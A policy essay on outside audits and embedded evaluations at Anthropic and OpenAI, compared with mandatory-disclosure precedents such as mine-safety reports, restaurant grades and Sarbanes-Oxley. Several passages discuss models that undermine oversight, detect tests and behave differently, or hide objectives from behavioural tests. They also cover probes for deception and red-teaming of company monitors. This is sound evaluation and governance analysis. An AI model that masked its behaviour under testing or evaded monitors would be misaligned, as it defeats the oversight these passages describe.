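- In a technical test, outsiders examine the model or the company's security directly. They might put their own biology questions to the model or try to break into the network. They can prove that a danger exists. If they find nothing, the model may be safe or they may have missed something.

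A company can do well on one of these audits and badly on another. In February 2026, a policy auditor at OpenAI could have read internal evidence, unavailable to outsiders, on whether GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy. But the auditor would still have had to decide what OpenAI's "ambiguous" clause meant.

Most outside work so far has been technical testing. OpenAI arranged for outside testers to assess GPT-5's autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking using their own methods. METR, which ran some of these tests, had written in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

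Testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, points out that a model can do serious damage while a company is still using it internally. A test just before release would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack. Apollo adds that the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot see by questioning the model, and that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

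### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, partly to check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September. Both companies also made pledges about outside assessment under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

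Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require some redactions. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

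OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and involved four organisations. OpenAI agreed a separate scope with each, and can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor | Team and duration | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Risks from Anthropic's models and how the company manages them | Anthropic can redact confidential material |
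| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Restrictions on talking to staff and on using what they say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | No published results on models in internal use only |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then the company's monitoring | In the first phase, only that one training run |
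| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers embedded with OpenAI staff | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, gives the most complete account of the terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It accepts no payment for the pilot, controls the text of its report, and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

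That was Altman's phrase, and critics have held OpenAI to it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

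The rules on conversations with employees matter most for finding broken promises. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An employee who wanted to report a breach discreetly would do better to use another channel.

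OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affected its conclusions. Many outside testers have lacked this protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

### What METR's first reports revealed

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. For one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it read a private version of the company's August report and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

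This is close to a policy audit, because METR compared Anthropic's judgement with the company's own rule. Companies have a motive to get this kind of judgement wrong, given the pressure that Karnofsky described. METR's disagreement shows that an evaluator with inside access can publish a finding that the company presumably didn't welcome, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic broke a promise.

The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the restrictions that came with that access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what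 is missing. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

No law in force required any of this. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme partly because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything", though he thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. The Hugging Face attack and the rivalry between the two companies are more likely causes than the law, since Altman made his promise after Amodei had made a similar one. Illinois had enacted its audit duty in July, so the companies may have wanted practice, but that duty covers compliance with a framework, and most of OpenAI's assessors are studying something else. The largest recent increase in outside scrutiny was therefore voluntary and happened at two early adopters.

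### What Europe, Illinois and California ask for

The EU Code of Practice concentrates on technical tests. Signatories promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate any model that poses systemic risk. The two main exceptions are when a company can show that the model is as safe as one it has already assessed, and when it has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. Signatories also review whether they have followed their own frameworks at least once a year, but they can do this internally. The AI Office, a public body, can use its inspection powers to check their work, whereas Illinois relies on a private auditor.

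Illinois will require a yearly policy audit. It would cover many questions that outsiders could not answer in 2026, such as whether Google ran the further evaluations it mentioned for Deep Think. The auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether the framework's thresholds are sensible.

The 2025 text of California's Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Auditors would have to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and there would be a public channel for complaints about their misconduct.

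In its spring 2025 text, Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), by Senator Jerry McNerney, offered developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage if they voluntarily had their AI models certified. The Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify models against standards that the bodies themselves developed. This resembles the private verification that Dean Ball favours, and it shares the weakness he identifies, which is that developers would choose which certifier to pay, so certifiers could compete by being lenient. A lenient certificate would still make it harder for victims to win damages.

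### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest precedent for a compulsory AI audit. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor examine the tool for bias within the preceding year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify the candidates.

The required audit consists mostly of calculating how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then dividing each rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool.

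For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor, or overrule a human conclusion. An employer can decide that its recruiters use the tool as only one factor among several, and it need not disclose that decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an observer who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt from the law or ignoring it.

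A later review suggests that the regulator had the same difficulty. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also found that the city's helpline misdirected most of their test calls on the subject.

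Frontier AI laws have a milder form of this problem. OpenAI and Google are clearly large developers, and neither could plausibly claim that the law doesn't cover its best models. It is less clear whether the law covers companies such as Amazon and Nvidia, which do not disclose how much computation they use. If one of them publishes no audit in Illinois in 2028, outsiders may again be unable to tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law. Legislators could fix this easily by requiring companies above the revenue threshold to declare whether they have trained a covered model.

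### Voluntary and mandated security in hospitals

Even when organisations comply, a compulsory measure may be less effective than the same measure adopted by choice. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) studied American healthcare organisations, which are subject to federal and state rules on protecting the sensitive records they hold. They compared investments made before any security failure with those made afterwards, using a statistical model of the time until the next failure.

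Organisations that invested before a failure later had fewer failures than those that invested in response to one, but regulatory pressure weakened the benefit of investing early. Kwon and Johnson conclude that early investments do more good when they are voluntary.

One explanation is that hospitals choosing to spend money on security start with their worst weakness, while hospitals under pressure start with whatever the regulator will check. The study cannot rule out a simpler explanation, which is that hospitals investing without pressure may have better managers and more skilled staff, who would have prevented failures anyway. For a new law, the relevant comparison is with what would happen without it. Late adopters who act only under compulsion would otherwise have done less or nothing, so a mandated investment can be worth having even if it achieves less than a voluntary one.

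Kwon and Johnson's later study, *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), examined hospitals that attested to meeting federal standards for electronic records, which include protecting the data. It compared changes in their breaches with changes at similar hospitals that had not attested. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not continue to improve the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose and later fell, and the study detected no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders. A similar attestation by an AI developer might improve its defences against hackers without doing much to stop an employee from stealing a model's weights.

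### Audits of internal controls under Sarbanes-Oxley

Accounting has the longest record of the kind of audit Illinois will require. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to assess its internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. For larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

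From late 2004, Section 404 applied to companies whose publicly traded shares were worth at least $75 million, while smaller companies had more time to comply. Companies just above the threshold are much like those just below it, so any abrupt difference between the two groups probably comes from the law. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used this natural experiment. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, which suggests less manipulation, but their audit fees roughly doubled. On balance, compliance reduced the market value of small companies.

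Congress permanently exempted the smaller companies from the auditor's opinion in 2010. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that the exempt companies saved about $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of them failed to disclose or repair weak controls that an auditor would probably have found. Ge and colleagues put the resulting loss of earnings at $719 million, and estimate that share prices were slow to reflect a further $935 million of bad news. These figures depend on a model's estimate of which companies had hidden weaknesses, so they are much less certain than Iliev's comparison. Both studies could be right, because audits can cost the average small company more than it gains from them and still expose serious problems at a few.

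The cost argument is weaker for frontier AI. Illinois limits its audit to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and even a $5 million audit would cost a company at that threshold 1% of its revenue. The argument would be stronger if legislators extended audits to smaller companies.

The audits also missed many weaknesses. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only a minority had reported the weakness at the time. This happened even though financial auditors have detailed standards, decades of experience and, since Sarbanes-Oxley, a federal oversight board that inspects their work. AI auditors in 2028 will have little of this guidance, experience or oversight.

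### Independence and the standard behind an audit

An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to report leniently. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, that already had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant, and the factories polluted less.

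Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture lacks these protections, as the company has acknowledged. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for the evaluation while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, although OpenAI still approves its staff and controls its access. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company.

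Auditors can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison with the government supervisors who work inside banks, because Anthropic can revoke METR's access but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

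The point about revocable access is hard to rebut, and only a law could prevent access from being revoked. The argument about social ties is weaker now than when Gyges made it in September, because METR has since publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement of its own threshold. One disagreement does not prove that METR is independent, particularly as it endorsed the company's more important conclusion that the risk was low. Stricter rules would also have a drawback while so few people know how to assess frontier models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

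The audit standard is a harder problem than the auditor, because an Illinois auditor will measure a company against a framework that the company wrote and can rewrite. If Anthropic uses its compliance framework for Illinois, the auditor may never have to examine the more detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy. As the earlier example of a promise suggests, the prospect of an audit could even encourage companies to write vaguer promises.

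Companies can also shape a voluntary assessment by defining what it covers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its outside assessors in September, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. Allowing time to repair a security flaw is reasonable because publishing it immediately would help attackers, but delaying disclosure of a broken promise would mostly protect the company.

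Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for audits. Companies do not make standard, clearly verifiable claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. A model may score well on a test of good behaviour only because its training taught it to do well on such tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence, so that many researchers can argue over it and develop standards. Anthropic's redactions in the METR report illustrate how far practice is from such openness.

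Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which developers would state specific safety claims and outside evaluators would try to verify or disprove each one. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this format. One claim is that training did not reward a model for undermining oversight, and another is that models have not tried to undermine oversight during internal use. These claims are narrower than "the model is safe", and an evaluator can look for evidence against them in training data and logs. A regulator could adopt the format without choosing a safety threshold, which would answer part of Ball's worry about officials writing technical rules.

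### Claims that behavioural tests cannot verify

Some safety claims may be impossible to verify by testing a model's behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that such tests can establish that a model has an ability, or how biased its answers are, but not that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective during a test produces the same record as a model that has none.

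If testers run 1,000 independent trials and see no misbehaviour, they can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. But a model that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail almost 3,000 times daily. More clean trials would lower this limit, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it recognises the tests and behaves well in all of them, even a million clean trials would not show how often it misbehaves in use.

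Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws and other governance documents with the access that independent verifiers normally have. They rate SB 53 among the worst mismatches, because checking for catastrophic capability and loss of control would require access to a model's internal workings. They argue that California kept the safety claims of SB 1047 but dropped the means of verifying them. They are right that SB 53 dropped outside verification, but it kept civil penalties, which they also list as dropped. The act also requires only descriptions of risk management, not proof that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can satisfy a law without anyone being able to verify the underlying claim.

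Seth and Sankarapu propose giving verifiers access to a model's internal activity. In one set of experiments they cite, researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on that activity. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Even with that accuracy, most of a probe's alarms could be false if deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also flag 999 honest responses, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Researchers also need known examples of deception to train a probe, and a model might deceive in ways the examples don't cover. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

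Embedded assessors have another way to look for problems that a finished model hides in tests, because they can study more than its answers. Apollo can look for rewards in the training data that would encourage a model to undermine oversight, and for attempts to do so during internal use. Transluce can read a model's raw chain of thought, the text it generates while working through a problem. Neither kind of evidence can prove that no problem exists, since a model's written reasoning may leave out what matters.

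An auditor can also test whether the company would catch a model that misbehaved, without having to determine whether the model has hidden objectives. METR has tested OpenAI's monitoring for weaknesses and has preliminarily agreed to do so again. In such an exercise, testers make a model attempt forbidden actions, or imitate one that does, and measure the share of attempts that the monitors miss. A developer could commit in its framework to keeping that share below a stated limit, and a later auditor could measure it again.

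## Other industries where voluntary disclosure became law

Legislators have made disclosure compulsory in many industries older than AI. Some of these laws are natural experiments, because they forced some firms to start disclosing while similar firms were exempt or already disclosed. The firms that had disclosed least usually changed most, although many of them left the market instead of complying. There is less evidence that disclosure made anyone safer, and later research has cast doubt on one of the best-known results.

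### Firms that had to start disclosing

Until 1994, American food companies could choose whether to put a nutrition label on most products. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used labels and supermarket sales records to compare salad dressings before and after labels became compulsory. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label, while most of the higher-fat ones did not. Unravelling had begun with the best products and stopped partway, as it did among the five AI developers in the earlier example.

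The fattiest salad dressings lost market share once their makers had to label their fat content. Many shoppers had evidently not taken a missing label as a sign of high fat, so the labels gave them new information. Because the law applied nationwide, Mathios had no unaffected shops for comparison, and some of the decline could reflect the growing worry about dietary fat in those years.

Labels can also change what companies make. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, compulsory labelling may at first affect manufacturers' decisions more than shoppers' choices. The same agency finds that labels are usually better at filling gaps in consumers' knowledge than at reducing harm to other people. This limitation matters for AI because a catastrophe would mostly harm others, unlike dietary fat, which mostly harms the person who eats it.

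Until 1999, small American companies could have their shares quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic market for shares not listed on an exchange, without filing accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A new rule, phased in over the year to June 2000, required companies to file if they wanted to stay. The SEC's *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004) explains that companies that failed to file were removed but could still have their shares quoted elsewhere, such as on the less regulated Pink Sheets.

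The accounting researchers Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz followed 5,613 companies through the change. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reported from an early draft of their study that 34% were still on the Bulletin Board in June 2001. Of the companies that had not previously filed with the SEC, 74% left. Most of the companies that left went to the Pink Sheets, which grew from about 3,000 securities to more than 6,000.

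*Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) found that the shares of companies that started filing became easier to trade. The rule required nothing new of companies that had already been filing, but their share prices rose and their shares became permanently easier to trade. Bushee and Leuz suggest that these companies benefited from regulation of the rest of the market. In the five-developer example, a mandate did nothing for early adopters, so the simple version of the theory probably understates what a careful firm can gain when its rivals have to disclose.

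The SEC imposed a similar rule two decades later. From September 2021, brokers could publish quotes only for companies that made current information public. *When Disclosure Pays* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) summarises Robert Bartlett and Colleen Honigsberg's study of more than 3,000 securities whose issuers had not been disclosing this information. Issuers of roughly 800 began to disclose. Issuers of the rest, about three-quarters, still did not, a share similar to that in 1999, and those securities lost their public quotes. The average number of dealers making a market in them fell from nearly six to fewer than three.

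Shares in companies that agreed to disclose beat the market by 19.5% over three days, and even companies with no revenue gained. This figure probably overstates the value of disclosure itself, because companies chose whether to disclose and investors were also learning which shares would keep a public quote.

A frontier developer can't leave the California market as easily as a tiny company could leave the Bulletin Board, and none appears to have left. But a developer can partly escape SB 53 by using a model only internally, which postpones the public transparency report.

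The European Union's 2014 directive on corporate social responsibility is closer in form to SB 53. It required large listed companies to report each year on social and environmental matters, starting with the 2017 financial year, but gave them considerable freedom over what to write. *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) compared companies covered by the directive with similar American ones. The European companies increased their social and environmental activities, and most of the increase came from those that had previously done and reported little.

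Ratings of social responsibility depend partly on what companies publish, so a company might seem to improve just by writing more. Fiechter and colleagues therefore also looked at new initiatives and changes in how companies organised their social responsibility work, and concluded that the improvement went beyond public relations. Other research on the directive found that flexible rules and weak enforcement did little for transparency at companies with little reason to disclose anything meaningful. Both findings could be right if the average company improved while the most reluctant ones published generalities.

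Timing also matters for judging SB 53. European companies started to change before the directive took effect, so comparing 2016 with 2017 would have missed part of their response. They had about three years between the directive's passage and the first reporting year, while Californian developers had three months between Newsom signing SB 53 and the law taking effect. By METR's count, no AI company published its first safety framework while the bill was moving through the legislature, so there is little sign that late adopters responded early, as European companies did.

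### Mine-safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports, in a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. They also had four business days to announce any "imminent danger order", which inspectors issue for the most serious hazards. The government had been publishing the same records online since 2000, so the law only changed where readers would find them.

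Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines belonging to the 151 affected owners with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. They measured how safety changed at the affected mines after the law, then subtracted the change at the unaffected mines over the same period. This removes any trend common to both groups, such as a general improvement in safety.

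Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% more at the affected mines, and injuries by 13% more. Citations for less serious violations, which owners did not have to report, did not increase, which suggests that inspectors were not downgrading serious ones. The safety improvement came with lower hourly output from coal miners, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

Even without the new reports, public anger after the explosion might have affected publicly traded companies more than private ones. Christensen and colleagues tested this with a 2006 safety law that followed similar disasters but applied to every mine. The two groups responded to that law in the same way, and they had followed similar trends in the decade before Dodd-Frank. These tests can't rule out every other explanation, but the study provides the strongest evidence in any of these cases that a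 disclosure law reduced physical harm.

Investors were probably part of the reason. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% when a company reported an imminent danger order in an SEC filing. Mutual funds also sold, especially those marketed as socially responsible. Their holdings fell more than twice as much when the order appeared in a filing as when it appeared only on the government's website, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. Few people visited the website, and anyone who did had to combine the records of individual mines to judge the company that owned them.

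This result complicates the prediction that a mandate has little effect on early adopters. The mine owners' records were already public, yet the companies changed when the law put those records in front of shareholders, who could sell. A similar law could affect Anthropic or OpenAI even if it required only information they had already published. But SB 53 mostly leaves that information on the companies' own websites.

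### The dispute over restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades in January 1998, two months after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Inspectors had long scored restaurants out of 100, but customers never saw the result. Each restaurant now received a card showing an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or the score itself if it was lower. Some cities in the county required restaurants to post the card immediately. In others, posting was voluntary for months before it became mandatory.

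This gave Jin and Leslie a rare chance to compare compulsory with voluntary disclosure in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. They used three years of inspections and tax records for 13,544 restaurants and accounted for changes in the scoring rules.

| | Posting compulsory | Posting voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hygiene score | +4.40 points | +3.25 points |
| Change in revenue with an A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
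| Change in revenue with a B | +0.7% | No clear difference from an A |
| Change in revenue with a C | −1% | No clear difference from an A |

Before restaurants had hygiene grade cards, their hygiene scores did not affect their revenue. Where restaurants had to post the cards, an A was then worth about 5% more revenue than a B, which gave owners a financial reason to clean their kitchens.

Scores improved almost three-quarters as much where posting was voluntary as where it was compulsory. Restaurants in the voluntary cities still received an official grade in a standard format, so the grade itself may have mattered more than the duty to show it. Jin and Leslie warn against relying heavily on this comparison, because owners may have expected posting to become compulsory soon and started to prepare. Every restaurant in the county also came under the new system at its next inspection, so no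 group remained ungraded for comparison.

Higher scores do not prove that kitchens were cleaner, because inspectors might have become more generous once a low grade could cost an owner money. To address this objection, Jin and Leslie used hospital records and found that admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 places around the world have adopted restaurant grades since the study appeared, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the adoption debates that later researchers identified.

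*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reproduced the 20% result and then showed why it was probably wrong. In the years before grading began, southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, caused mainly by contaminated eggs. The outbreak peaked around 1994 and was still fading in 1998. The original hospital data began in 1995, too late to show the rise, and the comparison group included northern California, which had largely escaped the outbreak.

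Neighbouring Orange County had no restaurant grades, yet its rate of reported salmonella fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also ran the original analysis as if the other southern counties had introduced grades that year, and found about the same "effect" even though none had.

Jin and Leslie (2019) reply that hospital admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accept that the difference from the rest of southern California is not statistically significant, and suggest that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. But infections had begun to fall across the region years before the grades existed, so the outbreak is the better explanation.

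Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but without the hospital result it is much harder to rule out that inspectors had become more lenient. Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), had concluded that New York's inspectors varied too much for its grades to be reliable. The grades clearly gave restaurants a reason to score well, but it is uncertain how much illness they prevented.

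### Promises and duties without sanctions

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a useful comparison for the AI industry's voluntary period. American chemical companies adopted it in the late 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required its members to accept codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters, but in the programme's early years it did not require outside checks or expel members that ignored the codes.

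In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the government's inventory of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare the plants of programme members with those of other chemical companies, adjusting for size and type of business. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted heavily for their type of business had also been more likely to join, which suggests that some joined more to improve their reputation than to be held to the programme's standards.

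Companies chose whether to join, so this comparison can't prove that membership slowed their progress. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this and also found that members' plants polluted more than comparable ones. But in a companion study in 2013, they estimated that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. Companies may have put more effort into preventing accidents because a single disaster damages the whole industry's reputation, while routine pollution goes largely unnoticed.

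The accident finding is encouraging for voluntary AI commitments, because a catastrophe at one developer would probably bring strict regulation for all of them. However, the Bhopal disaster was still recent for the chemical industry, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had experienced nothing comparable.

A legal duty can also be weak if nobody enforces it. In 2007 Congress required the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of finishing. Sponsors that failed to report faced fines of up to $10,000 a day. Anderson and colleagues (2015) found that, of 13,327 trials that probably fell under the law, only 13% had reported on time and 38% had reported at all by September 2013.

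Regulators clarified the duty to report trial results in a rule that took effect in January 2017. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that, of 4,209 trials due to report, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The two studies selected trials differently and neither had a comparison group, but clearer rules and public criticism probably helped. But compliance stopped improving after July 2018, and the government had not fined any sponsors by the time of the study.

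Drug companies and sponsors that ran many trials were the most likely to comply. Universities and small sponsors, which often had no staff assigned to the task, complied less often. Late adopters of AI safety frameworks may have the same problem, although any company with $500 million in revenue can afford to assign someone.

### The historical cases California's experts used

Governor Newsom's expert group also looked to other industries before SB 53 passed. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), describes three past failures at length.

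- Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first compulsory warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet. In 1998 the largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.
- Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative.
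- The internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a student's experimental program spread out of control and disabled or slowed 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day, but the underlying weaknesses remained as the network became commercial.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded from these cases that governments should act early, make companies disclose what they know about risks, and have third parties verify those disclosures. They called transparency necessary but often insufficient, because tobacco companies had distorted public debate even when good evidence was available.

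These histories are much weaker evidence than the natural experiments. They include no comparison with a similar industry that had to disclose, so readers can't tell how much a disclosure law would have helped. Bommasani and colleagues also chose cases in which secrecy ended badly, so an industry that kept its research private without hurting anyone would not have been included. However, they write that they are not suggesting AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies.

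The group's successful examples were pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. In all three, governments set requirements for the product or its use instead of asking companies to describe their own approach. Regulators review pesticides' toxicity and fine people who misuse them. California limits the height of steps in homes to 7.5 inches, and federal rules have required seat belts in new cars since 1968. These cases are better evidence for minimum standards and outside checks than for frameworks that companies write themselves.

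SB 53 left out the independent verification that the tobacco and energy cases were supposed to justify. The baseline standards that Newsom's office recommended in November 2026 would be closer to a building code. Writing a code for AI would be harder than writing one for buildings, because builders had learned from many collapses and fires which rules were worth having.

### What the successful mandates had in common

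The more successful laws generally produced measures that readers could compare, reached an audience able to act on them, had someone check the information, and created serious consequences for poor results or failure to disclose. The table compares the cases with the two main frontier AI laws in force.

| Case | Comparable measure | Audience able to act | Who checked | Cost of poor results or silence |
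|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition labels | Fat per serving | Shoppers | Federal regulators, with occasional sampling | Lost sales |
| Small companies' accounts | Standard accounts | Investors and dealers | Auditors and the SEC | Removal from the market |
| Mine-safety records | Citations and danger orders | Fund managers and other shareholders | Federal inspectors | Lower share price, fines, closure |
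| Restaurant grades | Score out of 100 | Diners | County inspectors | Lost revenue, closure |
| EU social reports | Few | Investors and campaigners | Limited checks | Little enforcement |
| Responsible Care, early years | None required by the codes | The trade association | Nobody outside the company | None |
| Clinical-trial results | Standard results form | Doctors and researchers | Public register showed what was missing | Large fines, unused |
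| SB 53 | None | Attorney General; watchdog groups through publicity | Nobody with inspection powers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Common headings, few common tests | AI Office | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover, restricted access to the market |

This pattern is only suggestive, because researchers study the laws that happen to have good data, and the cases differ in many other ways. The European directive is an exception, since Fiechter and colleagues found real changes even though it had few of these features. It applied to thousands of companies that competed for investors and staff, so concern for their reputations may explain some of the changes.

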